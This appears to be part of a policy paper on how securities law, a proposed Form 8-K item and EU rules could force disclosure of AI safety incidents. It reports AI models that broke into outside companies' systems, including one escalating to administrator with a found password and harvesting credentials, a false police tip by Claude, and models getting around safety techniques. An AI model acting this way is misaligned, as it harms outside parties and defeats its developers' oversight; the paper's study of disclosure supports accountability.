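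A practical objection to listing reportable incidents is that drafters may not foresee them all. Someone drafting a list of AI incidents in 2024 would probably have included biased decisions, false answers and leaked data, but might well have missed a model that breaks into another company's systems to find the answers to a test. The Supreme Court's 1976 materiality test covers such an event without amendment. A list can also give managers an excuse not to announce an unlisted event. But Form 8-K is itself a list of events, and the SEC added cybersecurity incidents to it in 2023. Supporters of an AI-incident item want a similar addition.

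The other practical worry is boilerplate, although companies already produce plenty of it under the existing rules. Ervine (2026), in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, searched company filings for warnings of an AI catastrophe. She found vague sentences about "ethical issues" and effects on society, which the companies presented as a danger to their own reputations. Fear of lawsuits explains much of this. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* quotes a corporate lawyer, Eric Juergens, who compares risk warnings to "a free insurance policy", because investors who have been warned cannot later complain that they did not know.

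In a February 2026 speech quoted in freewritings.law's *More on disclosure reform* (2026), Atkins suggested reducing this fear by protecting companies from liability for leaving out the effects of publicised events that are likely to affect most companies. Such a rule could spare a supermarket chain from having to discuss rogue AI. It should not protect a developer that hides its own model's failure, because that failure is neither publicised nor common to most companies.

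### How existing rules would apply to a model failure

A listed company's annual report must describe the material risks of owning its shares, under the heading "risk factors", and its quarterly reports must update them if they change materially. For urgent news, the company can file a voluntary Form 8-K, usually under Item 8.01, "Other Events". It can also file under Item 7.01, which companies often use to comply with Regulation FD. Neither item requires a company to announce a model failure, but the ban on misleading statements applies to whatever it says there.

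That ban, in Rule 10b-5, gives the existing system most of its force. Investors who sue under it must show, among other things, that a company knowingly or recklessly made a statement that was false or misleading on a material point, and that they lost money as a result. A half-truth counts as misleading, and JD Supra's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that half-truths omit "critical qualifying information".

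A risk warning can be a half-truth if the company describes as a possibility something that has already happened. The facts of the leading case, *In re Alphabet* (2021), resemble those of an internal model failure. In March 2018 Google discovered that a software flaw in its social network, Google+, had let outside developers see private data from users' profiles for about three years. It fixed the flaw, found no evidence that anyone had misused the data, and did not tell the public. According to the investors' complaint, an internal memo had warned senior executives that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports saying that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors warned that privacy and security problems could harm the business, but did not mention that Google had just found one.

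The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, and Alphabet's shares fell. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, let the investors' main claims proceed. It held that a warning about a future risk can mislead when the risk has already materialised, and it did not accept that fixing the software had made the problem immaterial. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

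The Facebook litigation extended this principle. Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that its business could suffer if outsiders improperly obtained or used its users' data. The company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, and that this harm had not yet occurred. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that the warning could still mislead, because a reader would have thought the misuse was hypothetical. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it without deciding the question. Other courts have been more lenient. The Sixth Circuit reasoned in an unpublished 2015 decision that risk warnings concern the future and are not meant to tell investors about the present. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings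 bind the federal trial courts.

If OpenAI had been listed, it would have faced this problem in the summer of 2026. Suppose its spring report had warned that its models might one day act outside their authorised limits, and it had repeated the warning unchanged in August, after tracing the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models. Investors could then have relied on *Alphabet*. They might also have challenged the July announcement, which described how the security team had discovered the activity but left out the signs that another team had seen in May. That claim would have been harder to win, because the investors would have had to show that the omission made the account misleading and that the people responsible knew about the earlier signs or were reckless about them.

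### The limit set by *Macquarie*

Under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the rule that covers misleading statements, a company is less exposed to liability if it says nothing on a subject than if it discloses only part of what it knows. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a limit on sulphur in shipping fuel that would take effect in 2020 and threatened demand for the oil. The company did not discuss the limit in its filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less of its storage, and its shares fell about 41 per cent.

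An investor, Moab Partners, argued that the SEC's rules had required Macquarie to discuss the limit, because companies must report known trends and uncertainties that are likely to affect their results. The Supreme Court unanimously held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) that breaking this requirement does not by itself support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b). The omission must make something the company did say misleading. In the court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had "dessert", but not if he says nothing.

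The Macquarie decision does not excuse companies from the SEC's reporting rules. Patterson Belknap's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* points out that the SEC can still act against a company that leaves out required information. If a model failure created a known uncertainty about a developer's results, the developer would have to discuss it in its next quarterly or annual report, but only the SEC could punish it for saying nothing about the uncertainty. The commission may not make such cases a priority under a chair who wants shorter filings.

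### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before its stock market listing, is the best evidence that existing law can bring out safety information. Its risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). They run to 69,800 words, over four times as many as in Meta's prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

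Much of this concerns how models behave inside the company. Anthropic's models write a large share of its code and do some of its safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that misaligned behaviour in this work could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". Anthropic also told investors that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques. It added that a catastrophic incident might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

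Publishing these warnings will make it harder for Anthropic to stay silent about later failures. If a misaligned model sabotaged Anthropic's safety research and the company repeated the warning without disclosing the sabotage, investors would have a claim much like the one in *Alphabet*, even if the model was never released. They would still have to show that the failure was material.

The prospectus also presents known incidents as facts, disclosing that four models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. A lawyer familiar with *Alphabet* would have advised Anthropic to include such details, because a warning that models *might* break into other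 companies' systems would have been misleading once they had done so.

Safety failures can also be expensive for Anthropic in particular. It emphasises safety to attract business customers, so a serious lapse would weaken a reason to choose its models and could lose it more business than a rival that competes mainly on price would lose. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says model failures could affect investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring regulation that hurts its business. A lot of safety news about a company in this position is therefore financially material.

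But the prospectus is weaker evidence about incidents that a company would rather hide. Anthropic had already published accounts of the break-ins by 9 September, so they did not become public because of securities law. Anthropic also wrote the prospectus under stricter liability than will usually apply to it as a listed company. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy shares issued under a prospectus can sue over a required material fact that the company omitted, without proving that it intended to deceive them. The annual and quarterly reports that Anthropic must now file do not normally carry that liability, and private suits over them will mostly have to satisfy Rule 10b-5 and *Macquarie*.

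A long list of risks can also make them seem mild. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as a routine problem and downplays the danger "quite a lot". In its statement about the break-ins, for example, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. This is compatible with its September conclusion that the models had been reckless in pursuing those tasks, but it sounds much less alarming. Whether investors could call it a half-truth would depend on what else Anthropic told them.

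### Safety frameworks as statements to investors

State AI laws give investors more statements to sue over. California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirement. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says the framework covers how the company protects its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and responds to safety incidents.

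Courts can hold a company liable under Rule 10b-5 for public statements outside its SEC filings if investors would be expected to rely on them. Suppose the framework that state law requires a listed developer to publish says that the company monitors every internal test of its most capable models, but it has left some tests unmonitored. A model in one of those tests breaks into another company's systems, the lapse becomes public and the shares fall. Shareholders can then sue under federal law over a specific false statement, and internal emails may show that managers knew about the gap.

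In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) cite Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, as a precedent. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and the full account came out only after California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued both companies. In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan let key claims proceed, after comparing Cruise's public statements with what it had to tell regulators. The comparison helped the investors argue that the statements were false and that Cruise knew it.

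The court dismissed the claims about describing the cars as "fully driverless", which investors would have understood to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel. But it could test whether the cars had "Level 4 autonomy", because an industry standard defines that term. Many terms in safety frameworks could be tested in the same way. Vaguer promises carry less legal risk for the company, since courts generally treat broad statements about a commitment to safety or compliance as puffery that no reasonable investor would rely on.

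This gives lawyers a reason to recommend vagueness, and Pao and colleagues advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public statements and to watch for words such as "all" and "every". That advice may reduce overclaiming but also make safety commitments less precise. State laws limit how much companies can hold back by requiring them to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents to the authorities. Even if confidential, those reports could later become evidence of what a company knew.

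### Who is left out

All of these tools protect people who buy and sell shares. Unless they had traded the developer's shares and lost money, Hugging Face could not have sued a listed OpenAI under Rule 10b-5 for the break-in, and the Philadelphia police could not have sued a listed Anthropic over Claude's false tip. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects as well as those of shareholders. But securities law does not require it to warn those people of a danger that is immaterial to its investors.

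Even investors may have to wait, because American law imposes no general duty to disclose between quarterly reports. In the *Alphabet* case, the newspaper report came about seven months after Google's discovery, and the settlement came almost six years after the discovery.

Atkins could reply that protecting the public is a job for safety regulators and that the SEC should keep to its own mandate. That division of labour is reasonable and supports leaving securities law alone, but it gives no reason to think that people outside the market will hear about a dangerous model in time to protect themselves.

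## The proposal for an AI-incident item in company filings

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose a Form 8-K item for serious AI failures, modelled on the one for cyberattacks that the SEC added in 2023. The new item could inform investors of a failure before the developer's next quarterly report. The four authors belong to the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American research organisation.

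Under the plan by Strauss and colleagues, the SEC's staff would first issue guidance on which AI events and risks are material. This guidance would not bind companies, but such guidance strongly influences what they file. The SEC would then add an item to Form 8-K requiring companies to report material AI incidents within days. Annual reports would include a standing section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, how the company tests and monitors its systems, and which outside models, data sources and cloud providers it relies on. Strauss and colleagues also want the SEC to keep prosecuting companies that make false claims about their AI, and Congress to bring large private developers under the reporting rules.

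### Which incidents companies would report

The proposal defines an AI incident as a development arising from the use of AI that has "a meaningful effect on the business". It includes examples and warning signs that should prompt a company's lawyers to consider whether the company has to file.

| Event | Role in the proposal | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic model failure, such as one that misprices loans | Reportable if material | Safety or business, depending on the failure |
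| Error that a company must put right for many customers | Reportable if material | Harm to customers |
| Major outage of an AI system | Reportable if material | Business continuity |
| Sudden loss of an outside model that a product needs | Reportable if material | Business continuity |
| Significant change to a model's safety guardrails | Reportable if material | Safety |
| Unusual rise in harmful outputs, or in users getting around safeguards | Warning sign | Safety |
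| Unusual change in user numbers, advertising clicks or loan losses | Warning sign | Business performance |
| Significant loss of computing capacity | Warning sign | Business continuity |

Most of this list is better suited to a company that uses AI, such as a bank or a retailer, than to one that trains it. None of the examples involves a model that escapes from a test or attacks an outsider, which is understandable in a paper from October 2025.

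An internal model failure could still qualify if "use" includes testing and the consequences affected the business. The proposed trigger is a change or failure with a meaningful effect on "operations, customers, compliance, or financial results". Had OpenAI been listed in August 2026, its two-week pause in training models intended for release would quite easily have counted as an effect on "operations". The Hugging Face break-in that led to the pause would have been harder to include, because OpenAI's customers lost no data. Investors might therefore have heard about the break-in mainly as the reason for a delay.

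### What companies report about AI now

To show that companies need a dedicated item, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings made by 1,741 companies between 1 November 2022 and 18 September 2025. They used GPT-5 nano, a small language model, to classify the tone of the 7,440 filings with enough readable text. It rated 66.6 per cent positive, 18.4 per cent negative and 15.1 per cent neutral. Nearly all the filings concerned commercial matters, such as licensing deals, contracts for computing power and financial results.

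The authors report that safety "rarely" features, but they give no percentage. In the Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), a post from the month before, they acknowledged that they had not yet fully analyzed the text. Tone is a poor substitute for that analysis, since a filing about falling sales is negative but may have nothing to do with safety. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how many material AI incidents these companies had. The figures could mean that companies hid failures, or that most had few worth reporting. Jia's *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* cites the figures as showing that filings systematically underrepresent model failures, which is more than they can establish.

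Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet together made only 56 of the filings. Strauss and colleagues conclude that a requirement for annual reports would reveal more about the largest companies than Form 8-K does. That seems right, although each of the five filed roughly two to three times as often as the average company in the sample.

By one count, 56 per cent of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk factor in their 2024 annual reports. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, examined annual reports from more than 7,000 companies. Strauss and colleagues cite it as evidence that even companies that discuss AI risks specifically, such as Netflix and Salesforce, use boilerplate language.

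The SEC Investor Advisory Committee's December 2025 recommendation resembles the SSRC's guidance and annual section, but it has no equivalent of the Form 8-K item. Jia notes that the committee wanted to fit its three requirements into existing parts of Regulation S-K rather than add a separate chapter on AI. Guidance may not be enough even for that modest aim. According to Radical Compliance's *Call for More Corporate Disclosure on AI*, the committee's discussion paper attributed uneven reporting on AI to several causes besides a lack of guidance.

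Jia recommends starting with guidance and adding firmer requirements later, as the SEC did with cyberattacks. The SEC's staff issued cyber guidance in 2011, the commission issued its own in 2018, and a binding rule followed in 2023. This gave companies time to prepare, but on the same timetable, AI guidance issued today would lead to a binding rule in 2038.

### The cyber rule, step by step

The SEC adopted the cyber rule by three votes to two in July 2023 (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies*, 2023). In explaining the rule, the SEC (2023) concluded that companies were still disclosing too little about cyberattacks despite its earlier guidance. The rule added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K for material incidents, and Item 106 to Regulation S-K, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risks.

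The process starts when a company discovers an incident, which the rule defines as an unauthorised event, on or through its information systems, that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. A series of related attacks can count as a single incident, so a company cannot avoid reporting by judging each small intrusion separately.

The company must then decide "without unreasonable delay" whether the incident is material. The SEC first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but changed the wording after companies complained that it would rush them into conclusions. A company may take time to gather the facts it needs, but it may not postpone a committee meeting or rewrite its procedures during an incident to delay the decision. If hackers have stolen its most valuable data, it may already know enough to call the incident material while still investigating the extent of the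 breach.

The materiality test is the usual one from *TSC* and *Basic*. The SEC refused to set a financial threshold because damage to a company's reputation can be material and hard to quantify. It added that a theft of information might seem financially minor and still be material because of the harm to customers or other people, though that harm counts because of its effect on the company.

The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The deadline runs from that decision, not from the discovery of the incident, so it can file weeks after the attack without breaking the rule.

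The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company. The SEC dropped a proposed requirement to say whether the company had repaired the damage, after critics warned that the answer could help attackers. If the company does not yet know some of the required information, it must say so in the filing and then file an amendment within four business days of finding out.

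The US Attorney General can delay a filing that would pose "a substantial risk to national security or public safety". The first delay can last up to 30 days, and a second can add up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a third delay of up to 60 days, only on national security grounds, for a maximum of 120 days in total. To delay the filing further, the company needs an exemption from the SEC.

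The SEC also reduced the penalties for missing the deadline. A company that files late keeps its right to use a shorter form when it sells new shares, and a limited safe harbour protects it from liability under Rule 10b-5 for failing to file. An AI item with the same protections would leave the SEC to punish most failures to file, although investors could still sue over a false or misleading report.

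Item 1.05 would not reliably cover attacks by a company's model on others, because it defines an incident by the danger to the reporting company's own systems and information. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had been listed in July 2026, Hugging Face would have had to consider filing. OpenAI could have argued that the intrusion endangered only another company's data, although the agents had also caused an outage inside OpenAI. This gap supports a separate AI item more strongly than anything in the SSRC's dataset.

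A copy of the cyber rule might have produced a fuller account from OpenAI sooner, though not a faster first announcement, since OpenAI published one the day after it connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to list what it did not yet know and report the missing facts as it established them. Instead, the public waited five weeks to hear about the warning signs from May. The SEC's original proposal would have required companies to disclose when they discovered an incident, but the final text of Item 1.05 does not specifically require this. An AI item should require it, along with when staff first saw signs of trouble, because both dates help outsiders judge how well a developer controls its models.

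### The cyber rule in practice

Strauss and colleagues write that the cyber rule "seems to have worked", and that companies now report attacks much faster and in a more comparable way. But they cite the 2023 rule itself as evidence, and the SEC published it before any company had filed under it.

Some of the first companies to file under Item 1.05 had not decided that their incidents were material. In January 2024 Microsoft reported that Russian state hackers had broken into the email accounts of senior executives. It said that the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it had not yet determined whether its finances would suffer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise made a similar filing a few days later. Both companies probably filed early so that the SEC would not accuse them of filing too late.

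In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to stop using Item 1.05 to report cybersecurity incidents they had not found to be material. He said the item was for material incidents only, and that reporting others there could confuse investors. He encouraged companies to use the voluntary Item 8.01 if an incident was immaterial or they had not yet decided whether it was material, and to file again under Item 1.05 if they later found it material.

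Companies seem to have followed Gerding's advice. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter to the SEC from five banking and securities trade groups, counts about 50 cyber filings under Item 8.01 since his statement. It also reports that Item 1.05 filings in 2025 fell to less than half the previous year's number. The groups conclude that voluntary filings are enough and that the SEC should abolish Item 1.05. But the fall is partly what Gerding asked for, and companies may be filing voluntarily because a mandatory item exists. A company that reports an attack early under Item 8.01 is in a better position if the SEC later asks why it did not use Item 1.05.

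The national security exception has had at least one prominent use. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and AT&T filed under Item 1.05 in July, saying it did not expect the theft to have a material effect on its finances. AT&T might have argued that it did not have to file, so the case suggests that companies will sometimes use a mandatory item for an incident that matters far more to the public than to their accounts.

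SIFMA and the other groups object that the delay procedure requires a company to provide detailed information while it is still fighting the attack. They also warn that criminals use the rule for extortion, by threatening to report victims who do not pay. In November 2023, a month before companies had to comply with the rule, a ransomware gang reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC. A disgruntled employee or a hacker who learned of an unreported model failure could make the same threat, though a misbehaving model is unlikely to do so.

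Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the cyber rule's success to strong enforcement, which has since weakened. The SEC's best-known cyber case was against SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to get into its customers' networks. In October 2023 the SEC accused the company and its head of security of misleading investors about its defences. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but allowed a claim over a security statement on the company's website, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. The events predated Item 1.05, so the case did not test the new rule, but it did show that the SEC had lost interest in punishing this kind of disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* reported in January 2026 that lawyers expected less aggressive enforcement, although the SEC had not rolled back the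 rule.

The rule may not last either. In May 2025 the same five groups petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, and in an April 2026 letter they repeated the request and added Item 106. Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying Item 106, according to JD Supra's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. The groups complain that companies' annual descriptions of their cyber defences have become so similar that investors learn little from them. An annual section on AI could easily become just as uniform, with every developer describing the same committees and tests.

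The banks' trade groups also argue that securities law should not single out one type of risk. They cite Atkins's refusal to require specific disclosures about AI as a precedent for abolishing the SEC's item on cyberattacks, which Strauss and colleagues cite as a precedent for an AI item. Under its current chair, the SEC is more likely to side with the banks.

Another SEC plan strengthens the case for an AI item. In May 2026, the agency proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). A developer that switched could stay silent about an incident for up to twice as long. Strauss and colleagues anticipated the change and argued that if quarterly reports disappeared, investors should get stronger reporting of individual events in return.

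### Why the trigger is the effect on the business

The main weakness of the proposal is that companies would still report an AI incident only if it mattered to investors. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police had no noticeable effect on Anthropic's business, so the new item would not have covered it. The largest developers could also absorb the losses from much more serious incidents. A $100 million loss from a break-in would be less than 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's value when it began trading, but it could bankrupt a start-up.

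Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) chose this trigger deliberately. Their paper, *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, distinguishes two accounts of AI risk. In one, a superintelligent system escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. In the other, AI is an ordinary commercial technology, and its dangers come from companies competing for profit and market share. They think only the second kind of risk belongs in company filings. Their main example is social media, which began as a way to keep in touch with friends and became addictive once companies needed to make money from it.

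Neither account fits the events of 2026 well. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was neither a commercial product nor anything like a superintelligence. A reporting rule that excludes rogue models as science fiction would miss some of the most serious incidents developers have disclosed so far.

Strauss and colleagues also give a more practical reason. They consider technical thresholds for a model's abilities arbitrary, whereas courts, boards and investors already know how to judge an effect on customers or earnings. This is an advantage, because a bank can calculate what a faulty lending model cost it, while experts may disagree for months about whether a new model is dangerously capable. The argument is weaker against a trigger based on actual harm to outsiders, which courts also assess routinely.

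A financial trigger should also have appealed to SEC chair Atkins, who insists on that test himself. Strauss and colleagues quote his advice to "stick to business" and ask what is becoming a bigger business than AI. He still rejected AI-specific requirements, so they gave up coverage of harm to the public without gaining his support.

Guidance could recover some of that coverage without changing the trigger. In 2023 the SEC accepted that harm to other people can make a cyber incident material through its effect on the company. The SEC could say the same about AI incidents, and add that a model acting outside its developer's control will often be material because customers and regulators would lose confidence in the developer. But those effects mostly depend on people finding out, and a developer that expects to keep an internal failure secret may convince itself that they are unlikely.

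## The proposal to require publication when the public is endangered

Another proposal would keep the filing, the deadline and the penalties but change the test, so that the rules also cover failures investors would never notice. A listed developer would have to publish a serious AI safety incident if it endangered people outside the company, whether or not the share price was likely to move. A break-in by one of Anthropic's models would then count as much as the same break-in by a start-up's model.

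### Impact materiality and the EU's rules

Under impact materiality, a company must disclose significant harm to outsiders whatever the effect on its investors. Double materiality means applying this test alongside the financial one. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count*, argue for adding impact materiality to AI disclosure, after finding that filings mostly leave out harms that cost the company nothing. They also suggest that authorities could make these harms financially material, without changing the financial test, by fining developers heavily enough for harming people. But authorities can only fine a company for incidents they know about, so this would do little to bring about disclosure of failures that no one outside the company has heard of.

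EU law requires large companies to apply double materiality in their sustainability reports. The general standard for these reports is *ESRS 1* (2026), from EFRAG, the non-profit body that advises the European Commission on such standards. Under it, effects on people or the environment can be material "irrespective of whether they are financially material". The reports' intended readers include trade unions and campaign groups as well as investors.

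A company applying the standard looks for harm connected with its operations, products and business relationships. It judges harm that has already happened by its severity, which depends on how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. Any one of these can be enough to make the harm severe. For harm that might happen, the company weighs severity against likelihood. American courts weigh probability against magnitude in a similar way, but here the magnitude is the harm to other people. If the possible harm is to human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood. A remote chance of disaster could therefore count under this standard, even though it may fall outside the EU's definition of inside information.

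The standard also limits how much credit a company can take for its safeguards. It distinguishes mitigation, such as containing an oil spill, from remediation, such as repairing the damage. Remediation in the same year does not make the spill less severe. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not have used the later rebuilding of the damaged servers to play down the Hugging Face breach. A company also may not discount a future risk because of a safeguard it has not yet put in place.

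Allmendinger and colleagues point out that none of the standards deals specifically with AI. A developer that found a material danger outside the listed topics would have to write its own disclosure.

The EU has recently cut these rules back, though it kept double materiality. In April 2025 it gave most companies that had not yet started reporting another two years. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) limited the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and net turnover above €450 million. The old rules covered companies that met two of three tests, including 250 employees and €50 million in turnover, according to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. The revised standards came into force on 10 November 2026 with about 60 per cent fewer mandatory data points, as Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* explains.

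The biggest American developers will probably still have to report. White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned* lists two thresholds for a parent company outside the EU: €450 million of turnover in the EU, and a subsidiary or branch there with more than €200 million. These companies first report on the 2028 financial year, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Omnibus I Update* (2026). They may leave out trade secrets and information that would endanger anyone's security or, under certain conditions, seriously harm their commercial position. A developer could fit many details of a model failure into those exceptions.

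The reports are also annual. If a model broke into another company's systems in July 2028, its developer might not have to disclose the break-in under these rules until 2029. The EU has a suitable test for danger to the public, but the US has a better precedent for urgent disclosure.

### The mine-safety filing

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Three months later Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Section 1503 of the act requires any company that reports to the SEC and operates an American mine, directly or through a subsidiary, to disclose its safety record. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* set out the detailed rules, which took effect in January 2012.

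Each quarterly and annual report must list, mine by mine, the serious violations, the penalties that inspectors have proposed and the deaths. Some events cannot wait that long. Under Item 1.04 of Form 8-K, the company must file within four business days of receiving any of three documents from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine inspectorate:

- an imminent-danger order;
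- a notice that a mine has a pattern of serious violations;
- a notice that a mine may have such a pattern.

An inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the operator to withdraw everyone except a few authorised people from the affected area until the danger has ended (govinfo, *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions*). The operator can challenge the order before an independent commission, but neither the commission nor a court may suspend it temporarily (govinfo, 2024).

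The filing is short. The company gives the date it received the document, the type of document, and the name and location of the mine. It does not have to consider whether investors would care. Chevron told the SEC that a single order or notice would not be material to a diversified company like itself. Such companies still had to report each one, because Congress had included no materiality threshold.

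The rule for mine operators is much easier to apply than the one for cyberattacks, because the deadline starts when the order arrives rather than when the company decides the event is material. The SEC kept the usual four days because the triggers are clear and managers do not have to judge materiality quickly. For the same reason, it refused to give late filers the protection from Rule 10b-5 that it later gave companies reporting cyberattacks. It estimated that each filing would take about two hours, although the mining company Rio Tinto thought the SEC's original estimates for the whole rule were 10 to 15 times too low.

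An outside inspector can be wrong, and the National Mining Association, a trade body, asked the SEC not to require a filing if MSHA withdrew the order during the reporting period. The SEC decided that the law required companies to report every order they received, though they could add that MSHA had withdrawn it. Companies made 116 such filings before December 2011, and in only five did they report that MSHA had withdrawn the order within four business days.

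The rule has gaps that an AI version should avoid. The filing does not describe the danger, and the SEC dropped a plan to make companies explain the types of violation in their periodic reports. Foreign companies that do not use Form 8-K disclose the orders only in their annual reports. If an AI item had the same exemption, Alibaba, whose shares also trade in New York, could wait until its annual report to disclose an order about one of its models.

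MSHA already publishes its orders online, so Item 1.04 mainly brings existing information to investors' attention. Even so, injuries at American mines fell after the disclosures began, according to a study that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. No comparable public record exists for AI developers, so outsiders would often first learn of a danger from an AI filing.

### Who could inspect an AI developer

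Item 1.04 works only as well as the inspectorate behind it. MSHA must inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and most surface mines twice, and it follows up miners' complaints. It issued between 549 and 630 imminent-danger orders a year from 2009 to 2011. But a government audit in 2010 found that MSHA had never successfully used its power to act on patterns of violations in 32 years. In 2009 a computer error had kept Upper Big Branch off the list of mines with a potential pattern, so even if Item 1.04 had existed then, the mine's owner would have had no pattern notice to report.

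No American agency has similar powers over AI developers. The UK AI Security Institute comes close in one respect, because it discovered Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in its own test and published them. But AI safety institutes cannot impose fines, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, and the UK institute cannot order a developer to stop a test. METR has investigated incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it depends on the companies for access. The state offices that receive reports of critical safety incidents mostly learn about those incidents from the developers.

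The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, require developers to reduce serious risks, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. A formal decision to do so would be a clear trigger for a filing. However, these powers apply to models on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

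An inspector also needs to be independent. In June 2026 Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against a federal export control, Fortune (2026) reported. That same weekend Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, celebrated his department's decision to expel the company. If an official in a dispute with a developer could issue the order that triggers a filing, he could damage the developer's share price without showing that any model was dangerous. Mine operators have some protection because a separate commission hears their appeals and inspectors apply published safety standards. AI has few settled safety standards.

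Legislators could avoid some of these problems by requiring disclosure after certain events as well as after orders. Mine operators must disclose deaths in their periodic reports whether or not an inspector has issued an order. A disclosure item for AI could require a filing whenever a developer finds that its model has entered an outside organisation's systems without permission. It would have covered the Hugging Face breach and the Claude break-ins, and nobody would have had to estimate their effect on investors or judge how dangerous the models were. It probably would not have covered the false police tip, since anyone may fill in the form on that website.

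However, a list of events would miss dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a model that helps a tester design a weapon. Somebody has to decide how serious such a result is, and the developer has a conflict of interest. An outside inspector would be most useful in these cases.

### The call for a Public Risk Statement

Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus. The statement would be broader than an incident report and would describe how the company's products could harm people who do not own its shares. He offers as a starting point a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam, which records who was harmed by each. His examples include people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and a doctor in Poland whose skills declined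 from relying on AI.

Much of the statement would be about human oversight. Anthropic would have to explain who checks the work of its AI, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. These are reasonable things to ask about, but several of his examples involve other organisations' systems, and Anthropic could hardly report on those. The statement would also suit slow, widespread harms better than a break-in that someone needs to know about within days.

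Anthropic already has a related duty. Because it is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law requires it to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. The statement must include objective facts and an assessment of the company's success. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

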